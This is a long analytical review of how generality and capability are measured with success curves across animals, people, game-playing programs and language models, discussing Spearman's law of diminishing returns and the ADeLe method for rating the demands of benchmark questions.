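The battery's difficulty scale came from a reference distribution. If that distribution is much wider than the subjects' results, everyone lands near the middle on every task and looks general. For example, with a normal distribution twice as wide as the results, subjects whose results were unrelated from task to task would still average about 0.87. A reader therefore needs to know the width of the reference distribution to interpret the 0.91.

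In 2018, Hernández-Orallo suggested a more ambitious comparison, plotting octopuses, hyenas, koalas, raccoons, primates and corvids by capability and generality. Biologists could then check whether a species' position was related to its social life or how much neural tissue it has. Ranking animals within their own species doesn't allow this comparison, because it places the average member of every species in the middle.

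The 2018 notes also give a reason to expect generality in some animals. Suppose a species can solve every task up to difficulty 10, and the effort of solving a task is proportional to its difficulty. For the same extra effort, the species could learn to solve all the tasks between 10 and 11, or a tenth of those between 10 and 17.6. The first option adds 1 to its capability and the second only 0.76, so general improvement is better, provided that all levels of difficulty are equally common. If the environment keeps presenting the same few difficult tasks, specialising in them can be better.

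### Programs playing video games

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 23 programs on 45 Atari 2600 games from the Arcade Learning Environment in two ways. In the first, a human player set the pass mark, and a game's difficulty was the percentage of programs that fell below it. The average γ was 0.88. In the second, difficulty was based on ranks, with the human included as a player, and the average γ was 0.83.

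These values should be compared with 0.67 rather than 0. When difficulty is the percentage of programs that fail, the group's average curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, which gives a γ of two-thirds. Programs that failed at random at each level of difficulty would all have roughly this curve. Programs whose ranks were unrelated from game to game would also have this γ over many games. The Atari programs were clearly more consistent than that, but the way the scale was built also raised their values.

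Similarity between the programs may explain part of the rest. In their earlier Atari study, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo collected about 40 techniques from a dozen papers and removed near-identical results, but kept versions of the same technique with different settings. Many were variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play from the screen. Related programs tend to fail at the same games, which then count as difficult, so each program looks general.

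The earlier study had to leave out some of the games that best separated people from programs. All the programs scored below the human level in seven games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, and above it in one, Krull. Item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a game on which every program has the same result, so the analysis excluded all eight.

Programs may have succeeded at some seemingly hard games by using a trick. Tennis had the highest estimated difficulty, but programs that were weaker overall were more likely to succeed at it. This may be because a program can avoid heavy losses by never serving. A success at Tennis therefore counts as success on a very hard item, even though it may have required hardly any skill.

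The second collection came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games. Each game had five levels, and each program attempted each level five times, making 28,175 trials. The average γ was 0.78 when Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combined the levels of each game.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used their 2018 formula to compare individual programs in this competition. AIJim, which chooses its moves by sampling possible continuations of the game, had high generality. Its results varied a lot, but the variation mostly followed difficulty. NovTea, a planning program tuned for the competition, had lower generality. Its results varied less, but that variation followed difficulty less closely. Unlike the Atari programs, these programs could look ahead with a simulator of the game, so scores from the two collections measure performance under different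 rules.

### A test on which machines were more general than people

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a program the same test. The subject moves between coloured squares, and so do two characters called Good and Evil, which repeat a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves rewards and Evil leaves penalties. The subject has to work out which is which and collect as many rewards as possible. A subject that moves at random has an expected average reward of 0.

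The researchers made 20 versions of the test, each with seven exercises, and gave each version to one person and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns by trial and error which actions pay off. The people, who were students and staff of a university department, averaged a reward of 0.237, and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The measure of difficulty was the length of the characters' pattern of moves after compression by a standard program. Rewards tended to fall as difficulty rose, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later plotted an average curve for each group and found that the two had similar capability but Q-learning was more general.

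One likely reason is that the human curve mixes 20 different people. For any group of agents measured on the same scale,

S² of the average curve = average of the individual S² + variance of the individual capabilities

If half of a group solves everything up to difficulty 4 and the other half everything up to 8, each member is perfectly general, but the average curve has a spread of 2. Differences in capability among twenty people add to the spread of their average curve in the same way, while twenty runs of Q-learning use the same program and differ only by luck. The average curves could therefore differ in generality even if the typical person was as general as Q-learning.

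Averaging can change other features of a curve as well. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives an example in which difficulty is the length of a task. People succeeded about half of the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. If the risk of failing were the same in every minute, their success rate would halve every hour and a half, reaching about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are good at correcting their earlier mistakes. It is also possible that each person's risk is constant and that more able people, whose risk is lower, account for most of the successes on long tasks.

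Q-learning also had the advantage of being tuned before the test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings for it, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and kept the best, while the people only got instructions. But Q-learning started every exercise from scratch, whereas people remembered the earlier ones. This may have weakened the relationship between difficulty and success for people, because a late exercise could be easier for them than its complexity suggests.

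Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Rejecting a test that gives an absurd result is reasonable. But if researchers keep only the tests on which people score highest, they can't use those tests as independent evidence that people are more intelligent.

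### Whether people are more general

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that their results suggest humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. Only a few of the experiments bear on this directly. People come out ahead in letter series and object recognition, but Q-learning does in the test with Good and Evil. The mazes had only human participants, and the odour and physical tasks had none. The average for the primate battery doesn't distinguish between the species.

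Average γ can't usefully be compared between tests, because each value depends on the range of difficulty, the number of items, the guessing rate and how well the difficulty scale fits the task. People on mazes had almost the same average γ as rats on odours (0.31 and 0.28), but this doesn't mean that people and rats are about equally general.

The choice of tasks probably helped people as well. The letter series and mazes are based on tests that psychologists designed for humans, and Atari games were made for human players. People can usually understand such tasks at once, so when they fail, it is probably because the item is hard. A program may fail even an easy item because it was not built for that kind of task. This is a real lack of generality within the battery, but a battery designed around machines could reveal similar gaps in people, for example in multiplying long numbers.

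In object recognition, on the other hand, pooling probably lowered people's measured generality. Averaging 1,472 people of different ability should have made their curve less steep, yet they still had the highest generality of the eight groups. That makes the result somewhat more convincing, although the narrow range of difficulty remains a problem.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper. On letter series and distorted photographs, people's success followed difficulty more closely than the success of most programs in the comparison did. The programs are also old, and include a version of Q-learning from 2011, game players from 2015 and image classifiers already in use by 2018. Their scores are not evidence of how general current AI systems are.

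### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives every subject the same problem in a form it can perceive and act on. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and Q-learning the same rules and changed only the presentation. People saw coloured squares and arrows, with neutral symbols for Good and Evil because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), a later paper on the same project, describes the goal as a test with a mathematical foundation for any kind of subject, including animals, hybrids and groups.

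Guimaraes, Zheng and Perona (2025) turned a maze from an earlier mouse study into a virtual game for humans. They found that humans and mice performed similarly and learned in similar ways, including through sudden insights into the maze's structure. They propose the maze task as a benchmark for comparing species and artificial agents. To compare generality as well, experimenters would have to give both species a series of mazes, ranging from some that every subject solves to some that none can.

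Preparation also has to be comparable. Q-learning had far more practice than the people it competed with, and animals also differ in their experience. *Chimpanzees' (Pan troglodytes) problem-solving skills are influenced by housing facility* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo et al., 2020) found that chimpanzees' problem solving depended on where they lived and how long they had been in captive care. If a researcher tests chimpanzees from one zoo and orangutans from another, a difference in generality may come from the zoos rather than the species.

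Small samples make this worse. *Trialling meta-research in comparative cognition* (Farrar, Altschul and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 116 published experiments on animals' understanding of the physical world. They covered 43 species, with fewer than three experiments per species on average. Results from five macaques can show that some macaques are reliable on easy images, but they are weak evidence about macaques in general.

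The analyst should calculate a curve for each individual before averaging the scores. Every individual should get the same number of items in each band of difficulty, because short tests underestimate spread and so tend to make the group with fewer items look more general. The difficulty scale also has to range from trivial to impossible for every kind of subject in the comparison.

### Later work on animals and people

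As of 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 analyses with new animals or people. Later work has mostly used the curve for other purposes. *On the Measure of a Model*, for instance, uses it in a theoretical argument about AI models.

The closest follow-up, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), reanalyses the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search a simulated arena for rewards, in tasks inspired by animal research. It replaces the single curve with a grid showing an agent's success for each combination of task features, such as the size of the reward and its distance. An agent called Juohmaru succeeded 54% of the time, and its failures were concentrated in the objectively hardest part of the grid. Another, y-yang, succeeded 70% of the time but was less predictable, because its failures formed a strange diagonal band. The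 method also estimates each agent's navigation ability, visual ability and noise level, which makes it possible to attribute a failure to a particular demand of the task.

A recent study of great apes has data that would suit a generality analysis, although the researchers took a different approach. Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* reports that they followed 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans for 18 months. Differences between individuals were stable over time, but an ape's performance on one social task did not correlate with its performance on another. Manuel Bohn, a psychologist on the team, says in Discover Wildlife's *Researchers tested the cognitive ability of apes* that researchers have long studied development and individual differences in humans, but that this perspective was missing for great apes.

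The lack of correlation is evidence against high generality across those social tasks. If the apes were fully general, their scores on all the tasks would correlate positively (a positive manifold), unless the tasks were too easy or too hard to separate them. Random error could hide this pattern, but that is less likely because the individual differences were stable. Calculating each ape's generality would also require knowing the difficulty of every item.

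## Whether more capable agents are less general

In 1927 Charles Spearman compared two groups of people who had taken the same set of mental tests. The mean correlation between the tests was 0.47 among people of normal ability and 0.78 among people of low ability, so the general factor, g, explained less of the variation in the abler group's scores. Psychologists now call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR). Taken at face value, it suggests that people become very able by adding separate skills rather than by improving at everything.

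Spearman borrowed the name from economics because he thought that the more mental "energy" people have, the less they gain from a little more. He also thought that hard problems require combinations of special skills, while people of low ability can draw only on their general resources. The psychologists Detterman and Daniel later argued that a deficit in a central mental process limits everything that depends on it, so people with the deficit do about equally badly on every test, while people without it can be better at some things than at others.

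The main objection is that the tests were too easy for the abler group. If most of its members get nearly everything right, their scores hardly differ, and the remaining differences are largely luck. Arthur Jensen put this in statistical terms, arguing that abler subgroups usually had less variance in their scores, which left less for g to explain.

### Correlations among perfectly general agents

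Individual generality helps to explain how an easy test could produce Spearman's pattern. Suppose every member of a population is perfectly general. A share p₁ of them solves one item and a smaller share p₂ solves a harder one. Everyone who solves the harder item also solves the easier one, so the correlation between the two items is

r = √[p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))]

This is positive as long as some agents solve each item and some fail it. It is 0.82 for pass rates of 50% and 40%, and 0.25 for pass rates of 80% and 20%. If difficulties and capabilities follow the same distribution, every pass rate is equally common, and the average of the formula is π²/4 − 2, or 0.467. This matches the 0.47 that Hernández-Orallo gives for the normal distribution, though the distribution doesn't have to be normal. (The match with Spearman's 0.47 is a coincidence, because Spearman correlated whole tests.)

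Grouping items into tests raises the correlations. If the tester assigns items at random, each test covers about the same range of difficulty, and a general agent gets about the same score on all of them. Two tests of ten items each would correlate at about 0.91, and two tests of 100 items each at about 0.99. The 2018 notes report mean correlations above 0.99 for random groups. If one test has the easier half of the items and the other has the harder half, the correlation drops to about 0.6. With perfectly general agents, no grouping can make the correlation negative.

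Conversely, positive correlations don't imply that individuals are general, as we saw with the population of copies with random errors. Those copies have flat curves, so their γ is 0. If each agent with a flat curve always fails the same items, the correlations also depend on how the items are grouped into tests. Hernández-Orallo gives an example with two such agents and two tests, where each agent passes everything on one test and fails everything on the other, so the correlation is negative.

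Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that a perfect manifold would necessarily mean all the agents have perfect generality. This is true for single right-or-wrong items, because correlations of exactly 1 require each agent to solve either everything or nothing. It isn't true for whole tests, where the scores of the copies with random errors can correlate perfectly.

Suppose that everyone is perfectly general and the test is too easy for some of them. A weaker group has capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 5, a stronger group has capabilities spread evenly from 5 to 10, and the items run from difficulty 0 to 6. Each person's score is the difficulty they reach, plus a random error with a variance of 0.5. Two such tests correlate at 0.81 in the weaker group but only 0.10 in the stronger group, where four-fifths of the people can do every item. If the stronger group gets items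 from 5 to 11 instead, its correlation is also 0.81. The easy test therefore reproduces Spearman's pattern even though neither group contains any specialists. Hernández-Orallo argues that unadjusted tests would show this pattern if people were highly general, but not if they had no generality at all.

### Harder tests for the abler group

Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, looked for tests that would challenge able people. They compared using typical intelligence tests to ranking competitive weightlifters with moderate weights. From 141 boys at an Australian school, they chose 25 with high scores on an earlier aptitude test and 20 with low scores. The boys took four tests, two of perception and two of abstract reasoning, first separately and then two at a time. For example, they looked for a hidden figure while listening for a changed note.

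| | High-ability group | Low-ability group |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between perception and reasoning, tests taken singly | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Correlation between the two paired tasks | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Variance explained by one factor, tests taken singly | 58% | 39% |
| Variance explained by one factor, paired tasks | 67% | 37% |

The pattern is the reverse of Spearman's. The variances of the scores were similar in the two groups, so Jensen's objection doesn't explain the difference. But the groups were very small. Fogarty and Stankov report a z-score of 1.70 for the difference between 0.44 and −0.02, which is just significant in a one-sided test. The usual formula for comparing two correlations gives 1.52, which is not significant. In a second test, the whole correlation matrices did not differ significantly either.

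In a second study, they gave four speed tests with easy items to 28 people of high ability and 29 of low ability. One factor explained about 60% of the variance in the high-ability group and 58% in the low-ability group. This fits their view that correlations are high wherever a test separates people well. But neither study included people with an IQ below 78, the range where they say the evidence for SLODR is strongest.

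Both groups in the 1995 experiment took the same tests, although *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes the more able group as solving harder problems and the other group easier ones. The experiment shows that a demanding battery of tests may reverse the pattern, but not what happens when each group gets items matched to its own level.

Larger studies of people mostly support Spearman. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that correlations between tests fall as ability rises. The effect can be modest. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, cite a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, grouped by their scores on a verbal test. One component explained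 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, first converted the scores of British twins to a normal distribution. One component still explained more variance in the low-ability group at ages 7, 9 and 10, but most of the differences were not significant.

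A meta-analysis can't remove a bias that most of its studies share. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (SLODR; Murray, Dixon and Johnson, 2013) points out that the vast majority of the evidence comes from traditional methods such as splitting people into groups, and that both SLODR and its reverse are easy to mimic. In a simulation in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020), low motivation, illness or trouble with the language was enough to produce the SLODR pattern if it affected some people more than others. A person who is ill may do badly on every test, which strengthens the correlations between tests among low scorers.

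Newer methods fit one model to everybody and look for several signs of SLODR at once. One sign is that the distribution of g has a longer tail at the low end. Another is that the scores of people with high g differ more from the model's predictions. Sorjonen and colleagues found that these two signs tend to exclude each other. When people with higher averages have more even scores, as happens when they reach the maximum score on a test, the first sign becomes more likely and the second less likely. They split four datasets, on intelligence, reaction times, Olympic decathlons and incomes, into 2,469 subsamples. Weighted by size, only 1.3% showed both signs.

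*Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (2021) concludes that small changes to a measurement scale can hide a real effect or create a false one. Correlations on ordinary human tests probably do fall somewhat as ability rises, but it is still unclear how much of the fall is due to the people and how much to the tests.

### Artificial agents

Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in artificial agents, where researchers have more control over both the agents and the tasks. One dataset came from the 2015 video game competition, with each of the 245 game levels counted as a task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, and 17,464 of the 29,890 correlations were positive. One factor explained 22% of the variance, so there was a g factor of sorts, but a weak one.

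The average may be somewhat too low. On some tasks no program won, and correlations are undefined when all the scores are equal, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the scores and then put every task on the same scale. As a result, the scores on those tasks are pure noise but count as much as the scores on any other task.

To look for diminishing returns, he sorted the programs by average score and formed overlapping groups of six different sizes, the smallest being five. Groups of 20, for example, contained programs 1 to 20, 2 to 21 and so on. For each size, he fitted a line to show how the average correlation changed as the groups became more able. Most of the six slopes were close to zero. Two were negative by slightly more than their stated margins of error, but these margins are too narrow because neighbouring groups share most of their members.

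Hernández-Orallo next gave more capable groups harder tasks. Difficulty was measured by the programs' failure rates, because the level numbers had a correlation of only −0.03 with the programs' average success. The correlations then seemed to rise slightly with ability, and two of the six slopes were clearly positive. The five best programs had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest tasks. But the variance of the programs' performance also rose, so Jensen's objection to Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR) applies equally to this reversal.

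The other setting was a ring of 21 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. Each task used one of 256 fixed rules to change the cells at every step. The agent sits on a cell, sees the two neighbouring cells, and can move and change what its cell contains. Its reward increases with the number of 1s nearby. The 400 agents were random programs of up to 20 instructions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, largely because some programs just write 1s, which helps under almost any rule.

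In this version, the correlations fell slightly as ability rose, but so did the variance. Hernández-Orallo then changed half the tasks to reward 0s and let the agents see their rewards, so that always writing 1s no longer worked. The average correlation among 256 new agents was only 0.004. When more capable groups got harder tasks, with difficulty based on the length of the shortest successful program found, the correlations rose with ability by a tiny but statistically significant amount.

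Hernández-Orallo concludes that SLODR does not appear in either setting. He also proposes the opposite hypothesis, a universal law of augmenting returns, under which more capable agents show stronger correlations if the tasks suit their level, but adds that two settings are not enough to support it. The settings are also a weak test of SLODR because there is hardly any g to diminish, and he concedes that agents this weak may have nothing to saturate.

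Language models do have a strong common factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated how much of the variance in four benchmarks it explains among models of different periods:

| Released | Models | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

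The fall from 92% to 64% looks like Spearman's pattern, since the later models are more capable. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of specialised reasoning models. But the last group has only four models, and scores for four models can vary in at most three independent ways. So one factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated, and a single unusual model can change the figure a lot. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy for the newest models, which scored close to full marks on them.

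### Thirteen correlations between generality and capability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replaced Spearman's question with one about individual agents, asking whether more capable ones have lower γ. Their 13 correlations are below, with the approximate size each would need to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Test | Agents | Correlation of γ and capability | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
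| Iris flowers, neighbour measure | 419 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
| Atari games, ranks | 24 | −0.17 | 0.40 |
| Atari games, human as reference | 23 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| General video games | 23 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Perceptual mazes | 496 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Chess, Reykjavik | 12 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Iris flowers, tree-depth measure | 419 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Physical tasks, orangutans | 53 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Primate battery | Not given | 0.14 | Unknown |
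| Odour span | 10 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Letter series | 60 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Chess, Leiden | 9 | 0.32 (recalculated: −0.53) | 0.67 |
| Object recognition | 8 groups | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Only three of the 13 are negative, or four with the recalculated figure for Leiden, and the median is 0.11. The paper concludes that the results don't support SLODR and if anything suggest the opposite. But most of the samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The most informative result comes from the mazes, where capability and generality were practically unrelated among 496 people. For letter series, more capable agents were more general, and this was also true among the 48 people alone (0.36). For the iris classifiers, the direction of the relationship depends on the difficulty scale.

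The 0.92 correlation for object recognition is the least trustworthy of the large ones because the images covered a narrow range of difficulty. The most capable groups still did well on the hardest images, so their curves had to end in a steep drop, which the metric counts as generality.

The sign of these correlations can depend on where the agents' capabilities lie on the difficulty scale. For example, if agents solve 90% of the items up to some limit and none beyond it, on a scale that ends at 20, the straight-line formula gives a γ of 0.97 for a limit of 5, 0.91 for a limit of 10 and 0.53 for a limit of 18. All three agents fail 10% of the items within their range, but the more capable ones count as less general because the same failure rate over a longer range produces a larger spread. A negative correlation would therefore not be good evidence that capable agents specialise.

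Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say they have reinterpreted Spearman's law, but their 2021 version is a different claim. Spearman's law is about correlations between tests within groups of people. In the earlier example of an easy test, everyone had a γ of 1, so generality did not fall with capability, but the correlation between tests still fell from 0.81 to 0.10. Spearman's law can therefore be true of a population while the 2021 version is false. The 13 correlations show that high capability did not go with low generality in most of these tests, but they are not evidence against the 408 human studies.

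### What effort buys

Hernández-Orallo also gives a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to be general, which underlies the example of the species that can already solve everything up to difficulty 10. If the effort of solving a task equals its difficulty, the total effort behind a curve is its moment. Extending the species' success to all tasks between difficulty 10 and 11 then takes ∫h dh = 10.5 units of effort and adds 1 to capability. The narrow skill, which solves a tenth of the tasks between 10 and 17.6, takes the same effort (∫0.1h dh = 10.5) but adds only 0.76.

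The narrow skill adds less capability because the new tasks it lets the species do are harder. Each unit of capability requires effort equal to the average difficulty of the new tasks, which is 10.5 for the general improvement and 13.8 for the narrow skill. Narrowness matters only indirectly, because a narrower skill extends to harder tasks for the same effort. With that effort, a skill that covered half of the tasks above 10 would reach difficulty 11.9 and add 0.96, almost as much as the general improvement.

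In the 2018 notes, Hernández-Orallo also simulates selection by creating 200 individuals with random results on 200 items and removing those that fail a requirement. He then measures the correlation between generality (1/S here, not γ) and capability among the survivors.

| Requirement for survival | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.01 |
| Capability of at least 50% | 0.08 |
| Limited effort | 0.39 |
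| Both | 0.62 |

A second version, in which success falls steadily with difficulty, gives 0.06, 0.09, 0.42 and 0.67.

The rise follows almost directly from the formula for spread, S² = 2M − Ψ². The plotted survivors suggest that the effort limit was a fixed budget, equal to twice the minimum effort needed for a capability of half the scale. With the moment M capped, an individual can have high capability Ψ only if its spread is small. On a scale of length 1 with a budget of 0.25, an individual with a capability of 0.50 can have a spread of up to 0.50, but at a capability of 0.55 the maximum is 0.44. The simulation illustrates this constraint and is not independent evidence that evolution favours generality. It does not include reproduction, and in the first version the survivors' curves are still nearly flat.

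The argument assumes that all difficulties are equally common, and the margin is fairly small. The general improvement adds 1/0.76, or 1.31, times as much capability as the narrow skill, so the narrow skill is better if its tasks are over 31% more common than the others. An animal that cracks the same kind of nut every day easily meets this condition. Hernández-Orallo expects to find general intelligence mainly in unpredictable environments, where many tasks are about equally likely.

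The advantage of general improvement depends just as much on all tasks having equal rewards. If the reward for a task were proportional to its difficulty, the total reward would be proportional to the moment. The species would then get the same reward from 10.5 units of effort whichever tasks it used them on, and general improvement would have no advantage. If rewards rose faster than difficulty, the species would do better to attempt the hardest tasks it had enough effort to complete.

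The sums also ignore the overlap between skills, counting the full effort for every task even when solving one helps with another. Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers, for example, has already learned most of what they need to multiply six-digit ones. To match the general improvement's gain of 1, the narrow skill would have to cover a tenth of the tasks from 10 to 20, which takes 15 units of effort if overlap is ignored. If overlap saves more than 30% of that effort, and the general improvement gets no such saving, the narrow skill achieves the same gain with less effort.

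Overlap can also favour generality if the shared part helps with nearly everything, as a better working memory might. But Hernández-Orallo cites a review of animal intelligence that describes the evolution of general ability as puzzling, since specialised adaptations may need much less additional brain tissue. One proposed answer is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that a large brain helps animals cope with changes in their environment enough to make up for the resources it uses.

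## Applying the curves to language models

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is a method for drawing success curves for language models on a large scale. Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, posted it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. One difficulty value is enough for a maze or a letter series, but language models get questions about drug doses, logic puzzles and the order of events. ADeLe therefore gives every question 18 difficulty values, one for each kind of demand.

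### Rating the questions

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in a textbook, and volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a written rubric describes every level with three examples. A nineteenth value, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong.

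Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, they aimed for level 2 questions that about one person in ten can answer, level 3 questions that one in 100 can answer, and level 4 questions that one in 1,000 can answer. Basing the scale on people has drawbacks for machines, but the levels don't depend on how the tested models perform.

The rule guided the wording of the rubrics and isn't a measured result. In the Sally-Anne test, the subject has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, although Anne has since moved it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. But most children pass it by about the age of five, while under the rule only one person in 1,000 should reach level 4. The levels probably put questions in a sensible order, but a step on one scale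 is unlikely to equal a step on another.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used each rubric to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and then settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers' agreement with each other before the meeting averaged 0.83.

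### One demand at a time

A curve for logical reasoning should show how success changes as the logic gets harder and everything else stays the same. But almost all real questions make more than one demand, and covering every combination of six levels on 19 scales would take 6¹⁹ questions.

Zhou and colleagues use what they call dominant slices. At level 2 of a scale, they keep only the questions that rate 2 on that scale and no more than 2 on any other. One medical question, for example, rates 2 for identifying relevant information but 5 for knowledge of applied sciences. If a model fails it, the medical knowledge required is the more likely reason, so they leave the question out of the curve for identifying relevant information and count it towards the curve for applied sciences.

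They then average the model's success at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The ability is the area under this curve, which the 2021 paper calls capability. If the curve starts near 1, the area is also the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 questions passed the filter. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, got 62% of them right and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the 699 questions at level 5 many times would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

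The slices only partly control for the other demands. At level 2 the other demands can't exceed 2, but at level 5 they can reach 5. If the demands tend to rise together, success falls along the curve for several reasons at once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how the demands correlate in the battery. A question that rates 4 on three scales, and no higher on any other, also counts in three curves, so one failure can lower three ability scores.

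The fitted curves also rest on few points. No question is rated 0 on everything, so level 0 is always empty, and the curve for Llama had no point at level 1 either. At the other end, the researchers add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. The hard end matters most for strong models. Suppose a model solves 95% of the questions at level 3, 90% at level 4 and 80% at level 5. Extending the S-shaped curve puts its ability at about 6.8, well beyond the hardest questions it has answered.

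### What the profiles showed

The 15 models were six from OpenAI, five Llama models and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. All date from January 2025 or earlier. A profile of 18 numbers describes each model's abilities.

Knowledge depended mostly on model size, so the large models had the most and the small DeepSeek models had much less. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were better at logic and quantities. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. Going from the second-largest to the largest model in a family added little on nearly every scale.

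The ratings also showed that benchmarks often measure something other than what their designers intended. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also had considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time had a very narrow range of difficulty, so they don't distinguish well between models.

To test whether the ratings can predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to estimate, from a question's 19 values, the chance that the model would answer correctly. For comparison, two other programs used the text of the question. One used averaged numerical codes for its words, and the other was a fine-tuned language model. Each score below is the probability that a program gives a higher estimate to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. The scores are averaged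 over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | 19 values | Word codes | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o was the most predictable model on familiar tasks, at 0.88. It was also the most predictable for the two programs that never used the question ratings, so the result is probably not due to GPT-4o having produced those ratings itself.

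The ratings are clearly useful on unfamiliar material, where the rival methods do worse. But their predictive power doesn't come only from the scales for cognitive abilities, because a program that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability still predicted fairly well. Much of a model's success therefore seems to depend on whether a question is familiar, how long it is and whether guessing works.

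On new benchmarks, the score was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores of strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 got 84% of the battery right, which left relatively few failures to learn from, and some of those may be due to errors in the answer key.

Predictability of this kind isn't generality either, because the program would do just as well with a model that solved only the hard questions.

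### A profile instead of a generality score

Zhou and colleagues write that their profiles could be the basis for a measure of generality, but they don't compute one. They fit a slope to each curve, which anyone could convert into a spread (how far the curve departs from a step). They interpret the slope as a sign of how well a demand predicts success. For example, the curves were steep for attention and fairly flat for knowledge of the social sciences.

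The paper uses an invented example to show what a single score would leave out. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

Suppose we test this model on equal numbers of questions for each demand, with every question making only one demand, and combine all the results into one curve. If each ability is a sharp limit, the model's capability is the average of its four abilities, 2.25, and its spread is their standard deviation, 1.09. Another model with abilities of 1, 4, 2 and 2 would have the same capability and spread, but it has enough of the second ability to answer the question.

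If the limits aren't sharp, the formula for groups from the comparison of people and Q-learning applies here too:

S² of the pooled curve = average S² of the separate curves + variance of the abilities

A profile of abilities contains only the second term. A model could have the same ability on all 18 scales, so that its profile looks perfectly even, and still fail questions at random on every scale. Publishing the spread on each scale alongside the ability would fix this. A single score combines both terms, but it assumes that a step of logic is equivalent to a step of chemistry, and the Sally-Anne rating gives some reason to doubt that.

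### Errors on easy questions

Zhou and colleagues open their paper by observing that language models can solve very hard mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. They support this partly by citing an earlier *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and others, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). It tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and compared the results with how hard the questions were for people.

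The models generally did better on questions that people found easier. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions where they made no errors, or only errors that a human checker would notice. Earlier models often avoided answering, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People frequently overlooked these errors when the questions were hard.

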